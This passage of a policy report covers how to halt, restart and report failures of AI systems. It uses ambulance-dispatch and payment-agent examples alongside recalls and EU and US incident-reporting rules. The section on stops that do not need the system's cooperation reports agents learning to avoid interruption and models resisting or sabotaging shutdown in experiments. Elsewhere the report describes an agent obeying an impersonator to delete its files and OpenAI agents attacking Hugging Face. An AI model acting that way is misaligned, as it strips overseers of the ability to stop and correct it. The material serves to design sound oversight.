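| Recall | The company disables or takes back every copy | Covers copies that customers run themselves | Slow and hard to verify |

Requiring human confirmation suits a system that makes one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of small steps an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving each step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern comes too late to prevent some harms. It proposes that the person in charge decide in advance which events return control to a human. For example, an agent that redirects ambulances could move crews freely but need a dispatcher's approval before leaving a district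 empty. This approach depends on someone foreseeing the dangerous cases, and the paper defends it on philosophical grounds but does not test it.

Anthropic combines withholding with a fallback in Claude Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests for potentially harmful work on software vulnerabilities. When they block a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so the user gets a weaker answer but can go on working. The company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

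Removing a permission is more dependable than telling an agent not to do something. Perez explains that when a language model "sends an email", it only produces a request, which a separate program with the right passwords carries out. If the ambulance service cancels that program's access to the dispatch system, the agent can't redirect crews, whatever the model writes. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise treat limiting an agent's privileges from outside the generative model as one of the main compliance problems for companies that supply agents.

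A software recall rarely requires customers to return anything. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending them an update, without taking any off the road. Recalling a model is harder because people can copy it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete the models it had built with users' facial data. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, since an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy survives.

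The service should choose the mildest intervention that covers the whole fault. If it knows that only chest-pain calls are affected, it can send those to a nurse. If it doesn't know how far the fault extends but can sort calls by hand, it should suspend the ranking first and narrow the restriction later.

### Why a safe state depends on the task

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*:

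- **Category 0**: cut the power immediately.
- **Category 1**: bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power.
- **Category 2**: bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

Cutting the power is fine for a fan that can coast to a halt, but a heavy spinning drum may need power to brake, and a robot arm may need it to hold its load. For the ranking system, killing the program without warning resembles category 0 and could leave the dispatchers with blank screens. Handing over the current list before switching off resembles category 1. A version of category 2, which will be useful for testing a repair, keeps the program ranking calls but hides the results from dispatchers.

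The same machine can also need its stop control to work differently in different places. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. This is because passengers who get out in a tunnel may be in more danger than those who stay on board.

A system can cause harm by picking the wrong safe state, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. By Cruise's account, the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet to clear the road, dragging her underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites a technical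 review which found that the car reached 7.7 miles per hour and failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. One of its cameras had shown the woman's feet and lower legs from the moment of impact.

Cruise designed its cars to often pull over out of traffic after a collision and otherwise stay where they were, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a filing with the American road safety regulator. The recall covered 950 units of the driving software because it could make a car pull over when the car should have stayed still. Each response is safe in some collisions, so selecting the right one depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit.

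The rule for acting on a single call suggests a better default. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody is under the car. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane, the car should move only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.01\%.$$

After hitting a pedestrian, a car can rarely be that sure. It should stay still until a person has looked.

A system can also become unsafe after it has been stopped. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. With no engine supplying the air brakes, their pressure leaked away, and too few hand brakes had been set to hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. A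 stop procedure should therefore state what keeps the system safe afterwards and who checks it.

### Handing the queue to human dispatchers

The ambulance service is in a safe state when competent people are sorting the calls. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the public a duty to maintain a defined minimum of essential services when an AI system stops, including enough capacity to triage patients. The staffing this requires can be estimated.

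Suppose that calls arrive at twice the average rate during the evening peak, or 83 an hour, and that a trained person needs $T = 4$ minutes to sort one. The calls then bring in enough work to occupy $a = 83.3 \times 4/60 \approx 5.6$ people continuously. With $s$ people sorting, the standard queueing model gives an average wait of

$$W = \frac{C(s,a)\,T}{s-a},$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the probability that a new call finds everyone busy. The model assumes that calls arrive at random and that some take much longer than others.

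| People sorting | Calls that have to wait | Average wait before sorting begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Eventually all | Grows for as long as the peak lasts |
| 6 | 80% | 7 minutes |
| 7 | 47% | 79 seconds |
| 8 | 26% | 26 seconds |

With six people, which may seem enough, the average caller would wait seven minutes before anyone judged how urgent the call was, so the service should plan for eight. It must know who the eight are and how quickly they can start, but it needn't keep them all idle. They could include the nurses who review flagged calls, trained call-takers, and staff at a neighbouring service that has agreed to help.

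The changeover itself needs an order:

1. The supervisor uses one control to freeze the ranking on every screen. Names, addresses and phone numbers remain visible.
2. Crews already on their way continue unless a dispatcher redirects them.
3. Staff ask about each waiting patient's breathing, consciousness, chest pain and bleeding, and move the most urgent calls up.
4. Staff sort new calls by hand, then return to the waiting calls for a full assessment.
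5. One named person confirms that no other program still uses the ranking, and tells dispatchers and crews that the manual procedure is in force.

The quick questions matter because a backlog clears slowly. If 20 patients are waiting when the ranking stops, eight staff can ask them all the quick questions in about 75 seconds. Fully assessing all 20 would take over half an hour, because new calls would occupy most of the staff's time.

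The final step, confirming to people that their alarm has worked, can affect what they do next. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing little or no response they climbed out onto the track.

The service should rehearse all this with the ranking actually switched off, including during a busy evening once quieter drills have gone well. A drill should measure how long the first manual decision takes and how many of the eight people turn up. Drills also keep dispatchers in practice at sorting calls, a skill they will otherwise lose because the better the ranking works, the less often they sort calls themselves. Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. The service could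 sensibly divide authority the same way, letting any dispatcher recommend the changeover and the shift supervisor order it without ringing a manager first.

### Six places to halt an agent

An agent's work can continue elsewhere after it is switched off, whereas a system that only produces a list loses its influence fairly quickly. The table lists Perez's six places for halting an agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What may continue |
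|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | Instructions the agent has already sent |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | No access to the chosen tool | Retries, or the same task through another tool |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The agent's program stops | The program may start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program, with tasks already under way |
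| The processors | Chip maker or regulator, in principle | No computing on that hardware | Export controls restrict who buys chips, not who runs them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment stops | Effects elsewhere, and the logs may be lost |

The list isn't complete. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components, and cutting off that channel would have been another way to disrupt them.

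Suppose the ambulance service pays its suppliers using a finance agent like those Nannini and colleagues describe, which read invoices, check them against orders and trigger payments. At 10 a.m. the finance manager discovers that a criminal has planted false bank details in 40 invoices of €10,000 each. Twelve payments have already reached the criminal. Eight are at the bank awaiting settlement, fifteen are in the program's queue, and the model is still preparing five.

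Stopping the model prevents only the last five payments, because the program will still send the fifteen in its queue. Shutting down the program's server stops those too, but may destroy the record of which payments have gone out, so the program could pay some suppliers twice when it restarts. Cancelling the agent's access to the bank account also blocks all twenty unsent payments, worth €200,000, but leaves the records intact. Only the bank can hold the eight pending payments, worth €80,000. The other €120,000 has already gone out, and the service can only try to recover it.

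The manager should therefore cancel the bank access, ring the bank, copy the records, and only then shut down the program and the model. Starting with the model, the most obvious switch, would lose time while the queue emptied.

Perez also recommends delaying when certain actions become irreversible. If the bank had held every payment to newly changed account details for 24 hours, and the fraud had begun that morning, the manager could have stopped all 40 payments. These delays also hold up payments to honest suppliers, so they should apply only to risky actions, with an exception for urgent purchases such as oxygen.

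### Stops that do not need the system's cooperation

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions without any concept of a stop button. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for using a busy corridor and 8 for using a quiet one, where nobody is around to stop it. Staff stop it on a fraction $q$ of its trips through the busy corridor, and it earns nothing on those trips. Its average reward in the busy corridor is therefore $10(1-q)$. Once $q$ exceeds 20%, this average falls below 8, and the robot can learn to use the quiet corridor instead.

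In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions can teach a learning agent either to avoid them or to seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can prevent both tendencies. One is Q-learning, which values each step by the best action that could follow it, so an action forced by an interruption doesn't count against the steps before it. Penalising an agent for evading a stop is less reliable, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh any finite penalty.

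In controlled experiments, some advanced models have resisted or sabotaged a shutdown, though the artificial scenarios do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. An external control is useful however often it happens, because cancelling a password or closing an account works on an agent that resists, one that has crashed, and one that has misunderstood the instruction to stop. The control has to be outside the agent's reach. If the payment agent can issue itself a new password, it can regain access after the old one is cancelled.

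#### Who may give the command

Agents can also be too obedient. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. A stop command therefore needs *authentication*, which confirms that it came from the apparent sender, and a separate check that the sender has the authority to give it. Neither check should depend on the agent's judgement.

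Authentication delays a stop, and a forgotten password can prevent it. The checks should therefore be lightest for stops that are safe and easy to reverse. Anyone on shift could switch the dispatch room to manual sorting with a physical button, while deleting data or restarting the ranking would require two named people. Perez similarly proposes that connected physical equipment, such as an oven controlled by an agent, should have a manual control that anyone present can use without a login.

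Attackers can target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down. The ambulance service should keep its stop control on a separate system from the ranking and test it regularly.

#### What to keep

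Investigators need the usual logs and a record of the commands people gave during the stop. Dispatchers need some of the logs immediately so they can see the queue they are taking over. Before anyone cuts the power, the records should be copied to a place where the agent cannot change or delete them. If copying would take ten minutes and people are in danger, the stop should come first, so the safest design copies records continuously.

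### Conditions for starting again

Aviation has the most developed practice for restarting. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and Europe followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered its own grounding on March 13, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA made the order effective immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing, because they could not stop in mid-air.

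The problem involved flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so returning the aircraft to service required a software change, new pilot training and regulatory review. In November 2020 the FAA lifted the grounding order and issued a directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The grounding order had set no date for the return. The fleet could return once the FAA was satisfied that the danger had been removed, even if the accident investigations were incomplete.

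Cruise followed a similar but less complete sequence. California suspended its permits for driverless cars, and the company halted operations nationwide. According to Shepardson, it updated the software in its supervised test cars and said it would repair the driverless ones before returning them to service.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 without a settled procedure for stopping or restarting access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order covered Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic cut off all users because it could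 not check nationality in real time.

The shutdown took several hours to reach at least one user. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model was still responding just before 9:58 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. A minute later he received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. The fallback made the stop less disruptive, but such a long delay would be serious if a model were causing harm.

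The restart began on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic says the classifier it added for the restart blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. A government testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards.

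Anthropic disputes that the stop was necessary. It says that in its tests, less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but the government never published its directive or a specific security finding, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' arguments. Airlines knew from the FAA's directive exactly what each aircraft needed, whereas Anthropic had to work out with the government what would be enough.

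The episode also shows that a company can stop a system only as selectively as its existing controls allow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Checking nationality would mean collecting identity documents from very large numbers of people in case such an order came again. Controls by account, region, function or model version are cheaper and less intrusive, and would help with more kinds of failure.

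The ambulance service can write its restart conditions in advance. Suppose the software company supplies a repaired ranking system. The service runs it on live calls for three days while dispatchers keep sorting by hand without seeing its results. Nurses check the flagged rankings as before. A working system should produce about 27 confirmed dangerous rankings in that time, and one that still has the fault should produce about 54. If the service allows a restart only when the count is below 40, the Poisson model gives about a 1% chance of rejecting a sound repair and a 2% chance of accepting a failed one.

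A smaller fault would need a longer test, and every extra day keeps callers on the slower procedure. So the service could restore the ranking for minor injuries first and leave chest pain calls to the nurses for another week. The service's medical director, rather than the software company, should approve each stage, because the company has a financial reason to think its repair has worked.

### The cost of stopping wrongly

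Making a car quicker to stop does not always make it safer. In 2024, soon after an accident caused by one of its cars moving, Cruise issued another recall because its cars could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes the recall, which covered 1,194 vehicles.

People also misuse stop controls. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. Hiding the control is a poor remedy. Washington's transit authority left its escalator stop buttons unadvertised for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. British railways penalize misuse instead, which leaves the control available to people who need it.

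Public orders can do damage on a larger scale. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued another order with much the same effect. Perez cites estimates that permits fell by about 71% and that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. The disaster itself probably caused part of both declines. Even so, the case supports requiring an official to explain why an order covers each system it stops.

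### Duties at several sites and orders to infrastructure firms

Perez proposes requiring every party that controls one of the six places to maintain a working means of stopping an agent there, and to use it when ordered. A shared plan, written before the agent goes into use, would also bind all of them. His incident data give the proposal some support. Of 35 incidents in which an agent could in principle have been stopped but no means or authority existed, he classified 30 as lacking the technology. The sample is small, and his coders agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it.

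The benefit of having several stopping points depends on whether any one of them is enough. Suppose each control works 90% of the time. If any one of three can end the danger, the chance that all three fail is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. If all three must work, as when a payment has to be stopped in several places, the chance of success is $0.9^3$, or 73%. Both figures assume that the controls fail independently, which won't be true if all three run on the same cloud. Adding controls also makes a mistaken stop more likely. If each of six controls has a 1% chance a year of triggering by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken stop that year is about 6%.

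The case for this duty is therefore strongest where a party can stop something specific, as when a model provider suspends an account or a deployer cancels an agent's permissions. It is weaker for suppliers of processors and electricity. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. This would work even if nobody noticed the danger, but a missed renewal could also shut down a hospital's computers, and whoever issued the renewals would have enormous power over the chips' users.

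Perez would also let a public agency order infrastructure firms to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other customers, and state the conditions for resuming and who certifies them. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need, and those affected could obtain prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would address its orders to the company that offers the AI system. American environmental law already lets the environmental regulator issue a comparable emergency order, for up to 60 days, when going to court is impracticable.

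The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, offers one argument for a binding power. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the worm, but a participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because members would have left. Voluntary cooperation is unreliable in an emergency where one unwilling company can keep an AI agent running.

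A serious objection is that infrastructure firms often can't tell what a customer's software is doing. A cloud company may be able to turn off a server but not pick out one agent running on it, and giving the company that ability could mean letting it inspect private data. Orders may also come too late. During the four days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, an agency would not have known which company's servers to name. And an agent could restart in a country where the order has no force.

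Governments could also abuse the power or use it on weak evidence. Requirements to give reasons and allow review reduce these risks, but a review days later can't help patients whose hospital has already lost its systems. The power would be easier to justify if it applied only when the provider and deployer could not or would not act in time, and if the agency first had to check whether essential services ran on the same servers. A sensible first duty for cloud companies would be to isolate a named customer's account within a set time, preserve its data, and confirm that the account has stopped running. If the account belonged to the ambulance service, the order would also have to give dispatchers time to take over the queue.

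## Reporting failures of the system: to whom, how fast and with what

Suspending the ranking at one ambulance service doesn't protect callers elsewhere, so the software company and the authorities need to hear about the fault too. Laws that require companies to report AI failures are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

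### Who must report what

In the EU, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the provider's reporting duty, sets different time limits for different harms. The AI Act gives no specific time limits for general-purpose models, so those come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises.

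| Duty | Who reports | To whom | On what event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Reason to think the system presents a risk | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Serious incident | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | Serious incident | Immediately once a causal link is likely. At the latest, 2 days for critical infrastructure or an infringement across several countries, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
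| Code of practice | Provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of an advanced model | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
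| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer of an advanced model | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The American laws cover much less than the European ones. California's definition includes a death or injury caused by losing control of an advanced model, but not one caused by an ordinary ranking error.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which that article applies, but like the monitoring duty in Article 72, it will have little effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

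The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, routes some reports through the AI Office. A provider that builds a system on its own general-purpose model usually reports there, and the Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. If an Irish company supplied such a ranking to a Spanish ambulance service, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority about a death in Spain, while the Spanish authority would depend on the ambulance service's own report to learn of it.

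### Indirect harm and the moment of awareness

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these duties by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the final version had still not been published after the July 2026 amendment. Companies can use the draft to gauge the Commission's thinking, but the final version could differ.

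A malfunction can count as a cause of harm even if a human decision comes between the two. Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, it is enough that the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the malfunction. In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the ambulance case, an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

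Suppose a correct ranking would have had a 90% chance of bringing a crew in time, and timely treatment would have had an 80% chance of saving the patient. The patient would then have had a 72% chance of surviving, so the death is reportable even if the family could not win a negligence claim against the ambulance service.

The test works badly for patients who were already very ill. If ten patients died who would each have had a 40% chance of surviving with a correct ranking, no single death passes the test, although the fault would on average have caused four of them. The Act sets a lower threshold for deaths, since the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a link. An instruction in the final guidance for companies to assess similar cases together could remove the doubt.

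The draft also excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider might use this to blame a dispatcher who accepted a low ranking without thinking. That argument should usually fail, because people who see hundreds of correct rankings predictably stop questioning them.

Other outcomes are easier to classify. A patient who survives with permanent heart damage has suffered serious harm, so the 15-day limit applies. If a nurse moves the patient up the queue in time, there is no serious incident, although the service may still have to report a risk. If screens go blank for an evening, lives could be at risk, but the two-day limit applies only if the disruption is also irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include the permanent loss of patient data.

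The time limits run from when a party "becomes aware" of the serious incident, a phrase the draft repeats without defining. It makes more sense to start them when the company knows of both the death and a malfunction that may explain it than when it has confirmed that its system contributed to the death. A company could argue for the later start, but Article 73 already requires an immediate report once the provider has established a likely link. Outer limits that started at the same moment would add almost nothing, and a company could postpone them by investigating slowly.

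European data protection authorities have faced the same problem with the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches of personal data. They consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and allow it a short time to investigate first. The Commission could adopt a similar rule, preferably with a maximum length for the investigation.

### The reports after one death

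Suppose the faulty update reaches the ambulance service on Monday, March 6, 2028, and the high-risk duties already cover the ranking.

| Date | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 6 | The update starts ranking some chest-pain calls too low | None |
| Tuesday, March 7, 4 p.m. | The system puts a heart attack at level 4 of 5, and a crew arrives after 50 minutes | None |
| Tuesday, March 7, 9 p.m. | The daily alarm sounds, and the supervisor suspends the ranking | The service tells the software company and the authority about the risk, without undue delay |
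| Wednesday, March 8 | The patient dies in hospital | None, because the service doesn't know yet |
| Friday, March 10, 10 a.m. | The hospital tells the service, and a nurse finds the low ranking | The service immediately tells the company about the death, then the authority |
| Saturday, March 11, 10 a.m. | The draft's 24-hour limit for "immediately" expires | The service must have sent its notices |
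| Monday, March 20 | Ten days have passed since the service became aware | Last day for the company's report |
| Monday, March 27 | Seven days have passed since a report on the last day | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures |

The company is unlikely to have the full ten days to report. It has known since Tuesday evening that the update may be faulty, so it will suspect a link between the update and the death as soon as it hears of the death, and must then report immediately. It can send an incomplete report first. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, whereas the code of practice requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

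Reporting by March 20 is safe, but the company might have longer. Under Article 73, the ten days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If "deployer" here means only one that files the report itself, the company's ten days start when it receives the service's message. The draft doesn't settle this, because it mentions only the provider in one passage and both parties in another. The difference is a day at most here, but it would be two weeks if the service had waited two weeks to tell the company.

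If the company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the draft transfers the provider's obligations to the ambulance service. The service can file a report, but it would struggle to investigate a model that it cannot inspect.

Reports to the authority are too slow to protect callers elsewhere. If the company and the authority both took all the time they are allowed, the authority's measures would come 20 days after the alarm. In that time, another ambulance service of the same size would misrank 200 chest-pain calls. The company can protect those callers much sooner if it acts on Tuesday's notice and warns its other customers. Neither article requires anyone to inform the family of the patient who died.

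Other laws can change this timetable. If the ranking software counts as a medical device, the company reports the death under medical device law, which also allows at most ten days, and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. If a cyberattack caused the wrong rankings, EU cybersecurity law may require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The draft classifies certain irreversible failures of critical infrastructure as serious incidents, but elsewhere exempts companies from reporting many of them under the AI Act if cybersecurity law already covers them.

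### Records to have and evidence to preserve

Investigators can examine Tuesday's call on Friday only if the service was already keeping records on Tuesday. Besides the usual log of the call and its ranking, they need to know which crews were free between 4 p.m. and 4:50 p.m., because a correct ranking would have made no difference if every ambulance was busy. The service should also record when each person learned of the alarm and the death, since the time limits depend on those times.

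The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a family generally has three years to sue under the new product liability directive. After a suspected incident, the service should copy the relevant logs to storage that is exempt from routine deletion.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft applies this to any change that could hamper the authority's assessment, including software updates, new settings, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files.

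The rule covers restoring last week's version, since that is a software update, but the company only has to *inform* the authorities and doesn't need their permission. It can therefore make an urgent repair within minutes by sending a short message, saving the faulty version with its settings, and restoring the old one.

The rule may take effect too late to preserve the evidence. In the timeline, the company could restore the old version on Tuesday night, before the patient dies and before anyone has identified a serious incident. If it overwrites the faulty version, investigators may never be able to reproduce the error. The company should save a copy before every emergency repair, whether or not it knows of an injury. If the system learns during use, the company also has to save regular copies, because each day's learning can replace the version that made the mistake.

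### How reporting fails

A report can reach every recipient on the list while the system keeps running. The ambulance service tells the company, the company tells the authority, and the authority tells the Commission, but the reporting duties, like the duties to stop, don't require anyone to confirm that the ranking has been switched off. The reporting form should include fields for whether the system is still running, where, and who checked. According to act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

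Sometimes the party that sees the harm doesn't know whom to tell. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI traced it to its own four days later. The code of practice allows five days to report a serious cyberattack. If that period began when OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement, the report would have been due about nine days after Hugging Face stopped the attack.

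*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. It argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. For example, a failed attack might cause none of the harms that make an incident serious.

Hugging Face had no reporting duty under Article 73 or Article 26(5), because it neither supplied nor used the agents that attacked it. Victims need somewhere to report an attack even if they cannot name the system behind it. An authority could then ask the AI companies whether any of their agents had been active at the time of the attack. California's SB 53 partly meets this need by requiring the state's emergency office to accept reports from members of the public as well as from developers.

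The recipient also needs enough staff, and it needs the power to act, which the state offices in California and New York lack. The Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several EU countries had not yet appointed all their authorities. It listed only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) that had formally notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more that were awaiting final national decisions.

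The AI Office is further along, having sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Yet in November the Commission still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter which points out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and urges the EU to develop the capacity to check them.

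Too many reports can overwhelm even a capable authority. The Commission's draft describes the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action. Suppose a country's ambulance services reported every caller who died, 50 a day, and one of those deaths followed a wrong ranking. At an hour per report, finding that case would take more than six officials working full time. If the services reported only the deaths of callers the system had placed in the lowest two levels, there might be three reports a day, which one official could read in a morning. This rule would miss a caller who died of a heart attack after being placed at level 3, so it should supplement the duty to report suspected links rather than replace it.

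### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Another advantage of a rule based on the caller's rank and death is that nobody has to decide what caused the death before reporting it. American crash reporting for automated vehicles already works this way. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. Companies originally had one day to report these crashes and had to send an update after ten. NHTSA extended the first limit to five days in June 2025.

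Between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, and 130 involving more fully automated vehicles. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or 70%. These counts don't show that Tesla's cars were the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and they sent it crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to use the counts to compare companies.

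AI authorities will face the same difficulty. The software company that monitors its ranking carefully may report 20 incidents while a careless competitor reports two. An authority should therefore ask how many calls each system handled and how the company found each incident. Penalising companies simply for reporting more will discourage them from looking for incidents.

Companies can also leave out the worst facts. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA after its robotaxi accident in San Francisco did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. A regulator that sees only the company's summary would struggle to notice such an omission, so it needs access to the underlying logs and video.

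NHTSA publishes its crash data, which lets outsiders look for patterns. But companies may ask it to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. Tesla has routinely had crash descriptions blacked out, so researchers can count those crashes but learn little about why they happened.

### The case for confidentiality

AI incident reports could become even less useful to outsiders. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The European draft has only an unfinished line about an alert system for other authorities. If the faulty ranking misjudged patients who described "tightness" instead of "pain", a competitor's system might make the same mistake, and the services using it would have no warning.

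There are good reasons to keep some of this information private. A report may contain a patient's medical history or explain how to attack a system that nobody has repaired yet. Early reports are often wrong, and a company that expects immediate publicity may let its lawyers remove everything useful. Employees have more to fear than the company does, since a dispatcher who reports that she accepted a bad ranking could lose her job.

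Aviation offers the best evidence that confidentiality can encourage people to report problems. The FAA set up a programme in 1975 for pilots and others to report safety problems, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details, then publishes the lessons in a newsletter and a searchable database. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection excludes crimes and accidents. The programme has received more than two million reports.

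The programme protects people who volunteer information about their own mistakes, so it is a weak precedent for protecting a company that the law already requires to report. A dispatcher or engineer should be able to report a problem in confidence, but the software company should still face penalties for late or misleading reports.

The authority can also publish the lesson from a failure without publishing the whole file. Within days of the death, it could announce that an update had made one system rank "tightness in the chest" too low, and advise every ambulance service to test its own software with similar calls. It could withhold the patient's details permanently and the company's name until the investigation ended. If some services were still running the faulty version, it would need to name the company sooner so that they knew they were affected.

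## Reporting dangerous users to the police

When a user tells a company's chatbot that he is about to shoot a colleague, the company can refuse to help him, close his account or tell somebody. In lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal court in San Francisco is now considering whether American law ever requires a company to tell somebody. The claimants rely on a fifty-year-old ruling about a psychotherapist.

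### The therapist's duty

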